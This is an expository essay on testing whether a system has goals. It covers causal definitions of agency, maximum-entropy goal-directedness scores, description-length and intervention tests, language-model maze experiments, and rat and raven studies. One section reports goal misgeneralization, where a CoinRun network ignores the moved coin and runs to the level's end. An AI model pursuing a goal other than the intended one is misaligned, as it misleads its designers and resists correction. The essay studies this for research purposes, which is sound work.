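Kenton and colleagues' definition works well once somebody has divided the variables into outcomes and mechanisms, but real systems don't come with such a division. Ryan Carey, who also works on causal models of incentives, raised this problem in a comment on their post. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. Carey doubted that these questions have objectively right answers, and thought the paper showed more about how hard it is to identify agents than about how to do it.

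Everitt, who co-wrote the paper, replied that repetition provides a natural division. The paper illustrates this with a program that repeatedly chooses between slot machines. Its choice and winnings differ from round to round, so these are object-level variables. The odds on each machine and the program's rule for choosing are mechanisms. The odds affect the first round's winnings, which affect the program's rule in the second. If we leave the first round out of the diagram, we get a direct arrow from the odds to the rule. We then treat the odds in both rounds as one mechanism, and do the same with the rule. The arrow is a terminal edge, so the program is an agent whose utility is its winnings.

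Everitt answered that the reflex would have been different if humans had evolved in a different world. It inherits its agency from evolution, as a thermostat does from its designers, and Everitt said the same of the ant. Everitt also suggested a narrower class of "proper agents", which don't merely inherit their agency. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. The ant probably wouldn't qualify, and neither would the thermostat or the wedge, but Everitt described these thoughts as only half-developed.

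Leventov argued that the appeal to repetition assumes that policies change slowly, whereas people can change a policy after a single event. For example, a shopkeeper might stop giving credit after one customer fails to pay. The missed payment is an outcome, but it changes the policy immediately, and customers who expect this will take it into account. So the division works best for animals in laboratories and programs in training, which face the same situation many times. Leventov also complained that if we can't intervene on a mechanism and know it only through its outcomes, it is "purely a product of the modeller's imagination". This is partly consistent with the paper's recommendation to use only mechanisms that we know how to measure and change.

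The result also depends on which variables the model includes. If the model leaves out a decision but includes its effects, the procedure labels the effects as decisions. Leventov concluded from a textbook version of the actor-critic program that it is best drawn as one agent, with the critic as part of the mechanism behind the actor's choice. Kenton expected that if a detailed model contained an agent, a less detailed one usually would too, though the number of agents might change. He had no results to confirm this.

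Everitt later said in the longer discussion that the experiments need only be possible in principle, because this makes informal arguments about agents more precise, and that the aim was never an algorithm that lists all the agents in an environment. This is a good defence in the recommender case, where the two readings of the diagram correspond to different facts about how engineers built the click predictor. It doesn't help with the reflex, because Carey and Everitt could agree about the result of every experiment and still disagree about whether a reflex is a policy.

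### Responding in the wrong direction

A response to an intervention is not enough to show that something has a goal, even when we know exactly what to change and what to measure. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, simulated rings of 210 cells, each of which was on or off. Ten neighbouring cells, the candidate agent, followed one rule and the other 200 followed another. The researchers flipped a single cell, ran the simulation with and without the flip, and counted how many cells later differed between the two runs.

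They calculated a *coupling* score from these counts. The score is positive only if the effects of a flip persist inside the ten cells and effects also cross the boundary in at least one direction. Of 2,000 pairs of rules, 1,625 had a positive score, even though the cells had no task to perform.

LuValle and colleagues then compared controllers that did have a task. We can picture each in a room that is equally likely to be too cold or too warm. Its sensor is wrong 10 per cent of the time, its memory 5 per cent and its actuator 10 per cent. One controller tries to heat a cold room and cool a warm one. A second has the same parts but does the reverse, and a third acts at random.

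| Controller | Coupling | Probability of the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | 0.758 | 0.788 |
| Inverting | 0.758 | 0.212 |
| Random | 0 | 0.5 |

Since two errors cancel out, the corrective controller succeeds with probability ½(1 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8), or 0.788. The sensor and the actuator each transmit 0.53 bits about their input, and the memory transmits 0.71. These figures are the same for the inverting controller, because reversing a signal doesn't remove any information. We therefore can't tell which controller keeps the room comfortable from a score based only on how much information passes through each part.

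LuValle and colleagues prove that a controller with a success rate of 0.788 must transmit at least 0.25 bits through each part. The proof assumes that the challenge is unpredictable, that it can affect the response only through those parts, and that no single response works every time.

These experiments changed outcomes but not mechanisms. If we permanently swapped the effects of heating and cooling, neither of the first two controllers would change its rule, so neither would be an agent by itself under Kenton and colleagues' definition. But intervening on mechanisms has a similar weakness, because their procedure draws an arrow whenever a policy changes, whether or not the change is an improvement.

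Suppose a second mouse makes the best choice in the first three rows of our table but goes left in the fourth, where it gets the cheese with probability 0.30 when it could have had 0.70. Its policy responds to both the ice and the cheese, as the first mouse's does. If it also behaves like the first mouse in the cutting tests, the two mice will have identical graphs. The theorem doesn't apply to the second mouse, because it doesn't always make the best response, but we couldn't tell this from the graph.

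In Jørgensen and colleagues' framework, something is an agent for a particular utility function only if its policy is the best one for that function in every situation, so the second mouse is not an agent that wants cheese. However, every policy is equally good for a constant utility function, so anything is an agent for that function. They therefore call an agent "non-trivial" only if its policy differs between at least two situations. The second mouse still qualifies, as an agent that is indifferent to everything and happens to change its policy. To exclude such cases, we need to choose a goal that favours some responses over others and compare its predictions with what the subsystem does. In the four situations in our table, "it wants cheese" correctly predicts all of the first mouse's choices and three of the second's.

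## How much does assuming a goal improve prediction?

The assumption that a mouse wants cheese correctly predicted all four choices of one mouse and three of the four choices of another. Tossing a coin would get about two of the four right for each mouse, so the goal accounts for only part of this success. MacDermott and colleagues' score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, measures how much assuming a goal improves prediction over random choice. The score varies by degree and, unlike Kenton and colleagues' procedure, doesn't require anyone to sort variables into outcomes and mechanisms.

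To calculate the score, we need a model of what something with a given goal would do. A model of a perfect agent would be too strict, because a single mistake would refute it. MacDermott and colleagues instead build one model for every possible level of success. For each level, they choose the most random policy that reaches it. This is the policy with the highest *entropy*, the average of log(1/*p*) over the policy's choices, where *p* is the probability of each choice. They choose it so that they assume nothing about the subject except its goal and how well it achieves that goal.

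Suppose a mouse can take one of three tunnels, and only one has cheese. The most random policy that finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time enters each empty tunnel 10 per cent of the time. If the real mouse makes all its mistakes in the same empty tunnel, this policy won't predict that pattern, because wanting cheese doesn't explain why the mouse prefers one empty tunnel to the other.

The score of a policy π for a given utility function is

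max over *q* of E_π [ Σ ( ln *q*(action | situation) − ln(1/*n*) ) ].

Here *q* is one of the models, *n* is the number of available actions, and the sum covers all the decisions. E_π is the average over what the subject does. We take the score of the model that predicts the subject best, then subtract the score of a prediction that treats all actions as equally likely.

### A mouse that usually finds the cheese

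In MacDermott and colleagues' example, the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1.

A model that sends the mouse to the cheese with probability *q* has an average log-probability of 0.8 ln *q* + 0.2 ln(1 − *q*). The maximum is −0.50, at *q* = 0.8. Guessing gives ln(1/2), or −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the best model assigns probability 1 to every choice the mouse makes. Its log-probability is therefore 0, and the score is 0.69 nats, or one bit.

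For a single decision, the most random policy at each level of success always has the same form. It gives each action a probability proportional to *e*^(β × expected utility), where β is the *rationality parameter*. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain. For the 80 per cent mouse,

*e*^β / (*e*^β + *e*^(−β)) = 0.8.

The two terms in the denominator must therefore be in the ratio 0.8 to 0.2. So *e*^(2β) = 4, and β = ln 2. (The perfect mouse's score is also ln 2, but this is a coincidence. Its own β is infinite.)

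For the two mice on the ice, going the wrong way is equally bad in all four situations, so the model assigns mistakes the same probability in each. If the four situations are equally common, the mouse that chooses correctly in all four scores 1 bit per choice, and the mouse that chooses correctly in three scores 0.19 bits.

A mouse that goes to the cheese only 20 per cent of the time also scores 0.28 bits, because a negative β fits a subject that avoids what the utility function rewards. Consistent avoidance is as hard to explain by chance as consistent success. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one can instead make the score negative whenever the subject does worse than random.

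A low score may mean that the mouse doesn't care about cheese, or that it has a poor sense of smell. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) separate these explanations by estimating a language model's abilities, working out how well it could perform a task with them, and comparing that with its actual performance. The score is 1 if the model makes full use of its abilities, 0 if it does no better than random, and negative if it does worse. A model with weak abilities can therefore score 1 if it uses them fully. But the tester has to supply the goal, so the method can't discover an unknown one.

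### What the score guarantees

Utility functions have no natural units, so it shouldn't matter whether we say that cheese is worth 1 or 2. But if we fixed β at 1, a mouse that always goes to the cheese would have an average log-probability of −0.13, and doubling all the utilities would improve this to −0.018, although the mouse and its goal are the same. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem by fitting β to the behaviour, so doubling the utilities halves the best β and leaves the predictions the same. They prove that multiplying a utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change the score.

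They also prove that the score for each decision lies between 0 and ln *n*. It can't be negative, because random guessing is one of the models. A policy reaches the maximum if it is the only best policy for the goal, or the only worst one. If two of a mouse's four moves lead to the cheese equally quickly, even a mouse that never makes a mistake scores ln 2 instead of ln 4, because a mouse moving at random would choose one of those two moves half the time.

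Scores add up over decisions. A perfect mouse that makes ten two-way choices can score 6.9 nats, and one that makes a hundred can score 69. The larger total reflects more evidence, so we can't conclude from it that the second mouse wants cheese more.

As with the stone in the maze, the score is zero for any outcome that the subject can't influence. This prevents us from mistaking a correlation for a goal. Crowing coincides with sunrise, for example, but a cock has no effect on the sun, so it scores zero for wanting the sun to rise. Rajcic and Søgaard object that in a maze without cheese, zero is also the highest score any mouse could get, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards cheese. That is true, but a score of zero doesn't mean that the mouse wants cheese, and we can't infer from it what the mouse would do if there were some.

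The last guarantee concerns intermediate goals. Suppose a mouse can press a lever that lights a lamp. Cheese arrives 90 per cent of the time when the lamp is lit and 10 per cent of the time when it is dark, and pressing the lever affects the cheese in no other way. If we give the lit lamp a utility of 0.9 and the dark lamp 0.1, every policy has the same expected utility as it would if utility were the number of pieces of cheese. Assuming that the mouse wants the lamp lit therefore predicts its behaviour at least as well as assuming that it wants cheese.

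MacDermott and colleagues prove that if intermediate variables account for the whole connection between a decision and a later outcome, and we allow every utility function over each, the score for the intermediate variables is at least as high as the score for the outcome. We can therefore detect a goal about next week without waiting until then, because it will already show up as a goal about tomorrow. The score doesn't distinguish a means from an end, but the cutting tests in the last section can.

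The condition about the whole connection matters. A driver who wants to get home quickly might take the motorway on half of all days and the back road on the rest, depending on the traffic. No fixed preference between the roads predicts her choices better than guessing, so her score for the road alone is zero. Traffic affects both her choice and her journey time, so we have to include it among the intermediate variables.

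### A walk along a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested the score in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without stepping on the cliff squares along the top row. Wind pushes it one extra square upwards 30 per cent of the time. The agent gets a reward of 10 for each step on a goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else.

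With a series of moves, the value of each move depends on what the agent does next. The calculation therefore starts with the last move, whose value is just its expected utility. It then works backwards, adding to each earlier move the value of the position that the move leads to,

(1/β) × ln Σ *e*^(β × value of each move from there).

When β is large, this is close to the value of the best next move. The program then raises or lowers β until the model achieves the same average utility as the agent. At that β, the model also predicts the agent best. The program has to be able to run other policies in the environment to do this, so a log of past behaviour isn't enough.

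When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues use a small neural network to assign a utility to each square, and adjust the network along with β. The program may not find the best utility function, so the result is a lower bound on the true score.

One experiment enlarged the goal region from one square to four and scored the best policy for each version. The scores below are in nats, and the unknown-goal scores are averages over several runs.

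| Goal squares | Score for the actual reward | Score with the goal unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues describe the scores in the middle column as declining. As the region grows, more policies do well, so doing well is weaker evidence of a goal. But the score rises from 16.8 to 18.9 when they add the fourth square, which they don't discuss. This rise can't be random variation, because the known-goal calculation gives the same result every time. Adding a square can also change which policy is best and where the agent spends its time, so the definition doesn't require the score to fall at every step.

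The unknown-goal score stays between 32 and 36 because the best policy always heads for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares is harder to satisfy than the actual reward, and it predicts the agent's route better. With four goal squares, the program therefore selects a narrower goal than the agent's actual one. With one square, the unknown-goal score should be at least as high as the known-goal score if the network can represent the actual reward. It is 3.5 nats lower, which suggests that the program did not find the best utility function.

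The other experiment used policies that choose at random on a fixed share of steps and take the best move on the rest.

| Share of random moves | Score for the actual reward | Score with the goal unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

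Both scores fall towards zero as the agent becomes more random, as they should, but the known-goal score is already surprisingly low at 10 per cent. This agent scores 2.4, while every agent that always took the best move in the other experiment scored at least 16.8 for the actual reward.

The likely reason is that the formula for β makes mistakes with large losses rare and mistakes with small losses common, whereas these agents make both equally often. Suppose a walker comes to two junctions, where a wrong turn loses 10 at the first and 0.1 at the second, and goes wrong 10 per cent of the time at each. To match the walker's average losses, the model has to assign a wrong turn a probability of about 10 per cent at the first junction and 49 per cent at the second. The walker then scores 0.38 nats, compared with 1.39 for a perfect walker. A model with the same error rate everywhere, like the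 one Orseau and colleagues used, would give the walker 0.74.

Mistakes can follow patterns that the assumed goal doesn't predict. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model navigate mazes towards a goal square. In some mazes it needed a key to open a door, and it always collected the key. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. If we assumed that the model wanted only to reach the goal square, we wouldn't predict this. We could add a weaker desire for keys, or say that the model associates keys with mazes and tends to move towards keys. Both would improve on the original prediction, and comparing them with random guessing wouldn't show which was right.

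### Random guessing is an easy rival

MacDermott and colleagues describe their score as evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. This is accurate, but most things we might mistake for agents are mechanisms that behave regularly, and the score doesn't compare the goal-directed policy with any of them.

The result can change completely depending on the rival model used for comparison. Suppose the cheese is now on the right 90 per cent of the time, and the mouse still goes towards it with probability 0.8, whichever side the cheese is on. The mouse then goes right on 74 per cent of its runs.

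| Rival model | Gain from "it wants cheese" (bits per choice) |
|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 0.28 |
| Goes right 74 per cent of the time | 0.10 |
| Turns towards the smell of cheese 80 per cent of the time | 0 |

The mouse's behaviour is the same in every row, and maximum entropy goal-directedness gives only the figure in the top row.

Psychologists have the same difficulty when they model human choices. In *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*, Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to play ten rounds of 30 choices between two buttons. In each round, the buttons had fixed payout probabilities that were unknown to the players and summed to 1, such as 0.75 and 0.25. People chose the better button 81 per cent of the time. A model that gave that button a probability of 0.81 on every trial would gain 0.30 bits per choice over guessing.

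Ostwald and colleagues prove that one of their models, an agent whose goal is to maximize reward and which updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, makes the same decisions as a much simpler rule. The simpler rule stores one number, which starts at 0.5. The number moves towards 1 if the right button gives a reward or the left one doesn't, and towards 0 otherwise. It moves a third of the way after the first trial, a quarter after the second, and so on. The rule chooses the right button whenever the number is above 0.5.

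This rule beats random guessing by exactly as much as the reward-seeking agent does, so we can't conclude from the result that people weigh expected rewards rather than adjust a number.

A rival model is more useful if it sometimes makes a different prediction. Ostwald and colleagues also consider a rule that moves its number a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest result. Suppose eight trials favour the right button and then two favour the left. The Bayesian agent's number is 0.75, so it chooses right. If the other rule always moves halfway, its number is 0.25, so it chooses left. We could use people's choices in such cases to judge which model describes them better, but not whether to call either one an agent. Arghal and colleagues similarly mirrored and rotated their mazes and found no significant change in the language model's performance, which is evidence against a simple habit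 such as favouring one direction.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, and allowing any goal makes this problem more serious. Orseau and colleagues' triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, and their test strongly favoured a device. If we can give each square any utility, we can assign high utility to the squares on the triangle's path. Suppose that only two of its four moves keep it on the path at each step. Assuming this goal would then gain 17.3 nats over random guessing, slightly more than the 16.6 that the device mixture gained. MacDermott and colleagues' measure has no penalty for the length of the utility function, so the triangle would look clearly goal-directed under it.

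### Which outcomes, and which situations?

Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if its own actions count as outcomes, by the same construction that gave the rock a goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore let investigators leave actions out. The score then depends on what investigators include and how finely they divide each outcome. For example, if we recorded only whether a mouse reached its cheese, we would miss that it always leaves a tenth of it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this dependence and recommend reading the score as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides.

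The choice of variables can also hide the goal of an agent that follows instructions. A robot that fetches whatever its owner asks for may bring every object equally often, so no fixed preference among objects predicts its behaviour. To detect its goal, we have to let the utility function depend on both the instruction and the object.

The score also covers only the situations the subject meets, so two subjects with almost identical policies can score very differently. Suppose a maze has two wings, and each of two mice would run straight to the cheese in the east wing but wander at random in the west wing. The mice differ only at the entrance, where one goes east and the other goes west. If each wing has ten two-way choices, the mouse in the east scores 6.9 nats there and the other scores zero. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They suggest that interventions might separate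 true goals, which would keep predicting behaviour in new situations, from goals that only happen to fit the old ones, but they leave this to future work.

Knowing an agent's goal isn't always enough to predict what it will do under an intervention. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI system that wants good outcomes for its patients and knows exactly how two treatments work in the population it was trained on. Treatment A succeeds for 40 per cent of these patients and treatment B for 60 per cent, so the system chooses B. We then use the system for patients who also take another drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a healthy level.

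The system might believe that A would now succeed for 20 per cent of patients and B for 80 per cent, or that A would succeed for 80 per cent and B for 40 per cent. Bellot and colleagues construct a causal model for each belief, and both models fit all the original data perfectly. So we could know what the system wants, and predict everything it did in training, without knowing which treatment it will choose now. Bellot and colleagues also prove exactly when an observer can rule out one of the choices. Ruling one out is generally easier if the condition the intervention imposes was already common in the original data. Here, 40 per cent of the original patients had healthy blood pressure, which isn't enough to rule out either treatment.

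## How can description length and intervention be combined in one test?

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test that both penalises an agent model for its length and scores it on interventions, but we can assemble one from published parts. Orseau and colleagues compare agents with devices and penalise length, but they score only the paths they observe. Kenton and colleagues intervene, but don't measure how well a goal predicts the response. MacDermott and colleagues measure this, but only against random guessing and only under ordinary conditions. They call the restriction to ordinary conditions the main drawback of their measure, and leave an interventional version to future work.

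To combine the parts, let *D* be a record of what a subject does under interventions that we didn't use to fit either model. The score is

[ log₂(1/*P*(*D* | device)) − log₂(1/*P*(*D* | agent)) ] − [ *L*(agent) − *L*(device) ].

The first bracket is the number of bits the agent model saves on the new data, and the second is the number of extra bits needed to state that model. A positive score favours the agent model, provided it also beats guessing.

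We need a length penalty even if we fix both models before collecting *D*, so that neither can have fitted chance patterns in it and a longer model has no unfair advantage. The penalty lets us choose between models that make the same predictions, and it stops us from rescuing a failed model with one new rule after another. It also has to cover any search for the subject, as it did when we tried a million subsets.

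### Food under a light

Suppose a subject repeatedly chooses left or right. A light comes on at one side, and food always lies under the light. Our device model is "go to the light", and our agent model is "get the food". We use invented description lengths of 6 bits for the device model and 16 bits for the agent model. Each model assigns a probability of 0.95 to the side it predicts.

In 100 ordinary trials, the subject goes to the lit side 95 times. Both models predict this equally well, and each needs 95 × 0.074 + 5 × 4.32, or 28.6 bits, to encode the choices. The total description length is therefore 10 bits shorter with the device model, and the difference would still be 10 bits after a million such trials.

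Now we put the food on the unlit side in every trial, leave the light as it was, and let the subject learn about the change. Then we record 40 more choices.

| What the subject does | Agent model (bits) | Device model (bits) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the food 36 times | 20.0 | 155.9 | +125.9 |
| Goes to the light 36 times | 155.9 | 20.0 | −145.9 |
| Goes to each 20 times | 87.9 | 87.9 | −10 |

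In the first case, the agent model saves 135.9 bits on the data and takes 10 more bits to state. In the second, the result reverses. In the third, both models fail, even though the score of −10 appears to favour the device. They fail because a model that treats each choice as a coin flip would encode the choices in 40 bits.

The size of the first score is a little misleading because most of it comes from the device model assigning high probability to a wrong prediction. If we had given the device model a 6-bit clause in advance, "guess if anything has changed", the model would have taken 12 bits to state and the data another 40, a total of 52. The agent model's total is 36, so its lead would have shrunk from 126 bits to 16. A 16-bit lead is still strong evidence, but a subject with a score of 126 isn't eight times as much of an agent as one with a score of 16.

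A negative score does not rule out a goal. A subject that goes to the light may have no goal, or its goal may be to reach the light. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) describe a similar case. They trained a neural network to play the video game CoinRun, running past enemies and obstacles to a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the network generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles. The goal of getting the coin predicted this behaviour poorly, but the behaviour was too competent to dismiss as aimless.

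The published experiment most similar to the combined test is a smaller one in the same paper. It uses the agent and device mixtures of Orseau and colleagues in a gridworld after the start or the goal has been moved. Any accessible square can be the supposed agent's goal, including the square where the real goal used to be. The values below are negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better.

| Path | Agent | Device | Probability of agent |
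|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old place after the goal moves | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck after the start moves | 72 | 69 | 0.067 |
| Reaches the goal from any start, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The second policy has the wrong goal by its designers' standards, but it still counts as an agent. Unlike our test, the experiment finds the best explanation of each path after the change, so a goal named before the change gets no extra credit for predicting the path.

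### Why one intervention isn't enough

Once we have seen the result, we can easily remove the first subject's 126-bit lead by adding a clause to the device model, "but go to the dark side when the food is there". If the clause takes 6 bits, the device model takes 12 in total, 4 fewer than the agent model, and predicts all 40 choices equally well. Repeating the same intervention 40,000 times wouldn't restore the lead, because the clause covers every repetition.

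A new kind of situation does help. For example, we could cross the passages so that the left door leads to the right side. "Get the food" already predicts that a subject who knows this will choose the door on the side away from the food, but the device model needs another clause to predict it.

| Situations | Device model (bits) | Agent model (bits) | Agent model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 16 | −10 |
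| 2 | 12 | 16 | −4 |
| 3 | 18 | 16 | 2 |
| 10 | 60 | 16 | 44 |

Here we have allowed the device model to be written after all the results are known, which favors it as much as possible. If we instead require each clause to be written before the trials it describes, the model's wrong predictions also count against it.

The table assumes that the agent model never gets longer. In practice, we might have to specify what the subject has learnt in each new situation. If that takes 2 bits each time, the agent model first becomes the shorter one at the fourth situation instead of the third. It is then shorter by only 2 bits, which is less than the uncertainty in any realistic estimate of the lengths.

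It isn't obvious that the device model should start with a shorter description length. There is a similar dispute about whether animals reason about what others see and want, or only follow rules about how others behave. *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* cites the philosopher Elliott Sober's reply to the common assumption that the rules are the simpler explanation. He argues that anyone who uses "simpler" to mean "more probable" has to justify the probabilities. We can avoid settling this by testing enough situations that a difference of ten or twenty bits in the starting lengths wouldn't change the result.

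The situations also have to differ in ways that are relevant to the models. Ten brightnesses of the light would count as one situation, since "go to the light" covers them all. Ten new places for the food might need only one clause, "go where the food was last time". A better test varies the food's place, the route to it and the action that obtains it, and also makes the food unattractive, as psychologists do in devaluation experiments.

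Langosco and colleagues needed a second intervention because moving the coin left two possible explanations. The network might have learnt to move right, or to reach the wall at the end of the level. They made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the network reached it, the network went through and kept moving right. The program's critic, however, gave its highest rating to a position just in front of the wall.

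### Who chooses the interventions?

An experimenter who can freely choose interventions needs surprisingly few of them, at least in theory. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how to infer what an agent finds rewarding by watching it in environments we design. A single maze is rarely enough. Suppose a mouse always takes the shortest path to one corner. It may like only that corner, or it may also like a square along the way, but a little less. We can tell which is true only by moving the walls so that the corner is far away and the other square is close.

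In their method for an all-powerful experimenter, the experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of places. One experiment can contain many such choices, so each experiment eliminates half of the remaining candidates for the best place. A similar series finds the worst place. For each of the other places, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst places, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. With 100 places, seven experiments find the best, seven find the worst, and seven more determine all the other values to within 1 per cent of the range.

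These 21 experiments depend on the strong assumptions that the agent always makes the best choice, that we see its whole policy, and that we can connect any place to any other. Real experimenters have to choose from a limited set of experiments, so Amin and Singh recommend always picking the one guaranteed to rule out the most reward functions, whatever the agent does. They prove that this strategy needs more experiments than the best possible one by only a logarithmic factor. They also simulated an agent in a 10 by 10 grid whose best square was worth 10. The best estimate from any single maze was wrong by more than 5 for at least one square.

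Experiments alone can't rule out that an agent is indifferent to everything, however many we run. The combined score avoids this problem. An indifferent agent should choose at random, so the indifference model needs 40 bits for our 40 trials, while "get the food" needs 20.

For our test, the equivalent of Amin and Singh's strategy is to pick the intervention for which the agent and device models' predictions differ most. This doesn't bias the result, even if we choose each intervention based on the earlier ones, as long as we choose it before seeing how the subject responds. Reporting only the successes does bias the result, and needs the same correction as any other search. For reporting the best three of twenty interventions, the correction is about 10 bits.

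The test can be biased if one person writes both models. Someone who hopes to find an agent may write a careless device model and then choose the interventions whose results it predicts worst. A sensible precaution is to ask someone who doubts that the subject is an agent to write the device model and choose half of the interventions.

### Could the subject have known?

If we secretly move the food for a single trial, a subject seeking food will go to the light, and so will one that merely follows lights, so the trial can't distinguish them. Kenton and colleagues list the conditions for detecting a decision by experiment. The model must include the goal or an intermediate step towards it, and the goal must matter enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. Some available change must also alter the agent's best policy, and the agent must be able to adapt its policy to that change. We can often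 just tell people about the change, but a mouse has to learn about it from repeated trials.

This lets defenders of the agent model excuse any failure by saying that the subject wants the food but hasn't noticed that it moved. The description-length penalty limits such excuses because each one makes the model longer. If this excuse takes 6 bits, the agent model for the subject that went to the light grows to 22 bits, and the data take another 20, for a total of 42. The device model's total is 26, which is still 16 bits shorter. But it would be better to check separately what the subject knows, and to decide in advance how many learning trials to allow.

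Learning trials create another problem, because our subject finds food each time it turns away from the light. This could gradually replace one habit with another, and the subject would pass the test without any goal guiding its individual choices. Kenton and colleagues might accept that result, since they are willing to count a learning process as part of the agent. But to find out whether the subject chooses a side *in order to* get food, we need it to learn about the change without practising the response.

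An experiment on ravens shows how to arrange this, although it was designed to study whether ravens understand that others can see. Ravens that are hiding food finish faster when another raven is watching, and go back less often to improve the hiding place. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, first taught ravens to look through a peephole and find food that a person had hidden in the next room. Each bird had to find it within 30 seconds, twice in a row on two consecutive days. This separately checked that the birds knew what a peephole was for, before any of them had hidden food near an open one.

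In the test, Bugnyar and colleagues covered the windows between the rooms, left one peephole open, and played the sounds of another raven from a loudspeaker in the empty room. The nine birds finished hiding their food faster, and went back less often to improve the hiding places, than they did with the windows covered and the peepholes closed. Bugnyar and colleagues conclude that no set of links between particular stimuli and responses can explain the whole pattern.

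That seems too strong. Once we know the result, the single clause "hurry when a hole is open and ravens are calling" would cover it. Bugnyar and colleagues also never played the recording with both peepholes closed. They answer that a strange sound would have made the birds cautious in general, whereas the birds still went back to look at their hiding places and only avoided touching them. This is reasonable, but a direct comparison would have been better.

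A second prediction had weaker support. Each peephole gives a view of only part of the room, so a bird that fully understood the danger should hide its food in the other part. The ravens made an average of 2.78 hiding places out of view and 1.78 in view, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To predict both results, a mental-state model would therefore need its own extra clause saying that ravens don't work out viewing angles.

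### Changes that break the subject

A change to the surroundings can disable a subject instead of testing its goal. A new arrangement may frighten an animal, and a neural network may fail on inputs unlike those in its training. In the gridworld experiment of Langosco and colleagues, the policy that got stuck had memorised one route and moved at random anywhere else. The device mixture explained its path slightly better than the agent mixture did, so the method correctly classified it as not acting like an agent. But the method had no third category for a subject that had stopped working.

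Partial damage is harder to spot. Suppose our subject becomes clumsy after we move the food, and goes to it on only 28 of the 40 trials. The agent model needs 53.9 bits to encode the results and the device model needs 121.9, so the score is +58. Random guessing needs only 40 bits, so the agent model predicts worse than a coin flip even though it scores well above the device model.

Both models still assume the old success rate of 95 per cent, which may no longer hold. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* found that the ranking of language models by goal-directedness stayed roughly the same across four tasks. This is some evidence that competence carries over between tasks, but a subject's success rate can change even if its rank doesn't. We can instead let each model fit a new rate of at least one half. Without that limit, "go to the light, but usually fail" would amount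 to predicting that the subject goes to the food. The agent model then needs 35.3 bits and the device model 40, and the score falls from +58 to about −5. At this rate, it would take about 85 trials, rather than 40, to make up for the agent model's extra 10 bits.

Arghal and colleagues deal with the problem by running standard tests of ability before they change anything. They also separate changes that make a task harder from changes that don't, such as mirroring a maze. The harder tasks lowered their language model's performance. In our example, we could make the unlit side as easy to reach as the lit one, and put the food back under the light after the test. If the subject then finds the food less often than the 95 per cent it managed before, we have probably damaged the subject, and should discard the trials whichever model they support.

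## What have intervention tests found in animals and neural networks?

Psychologists ran a version of the food-and-light test on rats more than forty years ago. A trained rat presses a lever, and food arrives. According to the agent model, the rat wants the food and has learnt that pressing brings it. The device model comes from psychologist Edward Thorndike's *law of effect*, which holds that a reward strengthens the connection between a situation and what the animal has just done in it. After enough rewards, the sight of the lever sets off a press without the rat needing to expect food. Both models predict that the rat will press, so the experimenters had to change something to tell the models apart.

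### Making the food disgusting

In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) defend two criteria they proposed in 1990 for explaining an animal's action by a goal. The *belief criterion* requires evidence that the animal knows what its action causes, and the *desire criterion* requires evidence that it wants that result. According to *GOALIATH*, a more recent theory of goal-directed behaviour, even these criteria make some unnecessary theoretical assumptions. They are still useful here because each can be tested by an intervention. Dickinson and Pérez (2018) explain in *Actions and Habits* that we test for desire by changing the value of the outcome, and for belief by checking that the animal responds to this change *because* its action produces the outcome.

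Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave hungry rats two kinds of food. The rats had to press a lever for one kind and got the other free. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in a second they alternated within each session. The researchers then gave each rat an aversion to one of the foods by making it ill after it ate that food. This was the food they had worked for in the experimental group and the free food in the control group. Both groups could then press the lever again, but no food came.

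In both experiments, the control rats pressed more than the rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for. The law of effect doesn't predict this difference, because both groups had earned the same rewards for pressing.

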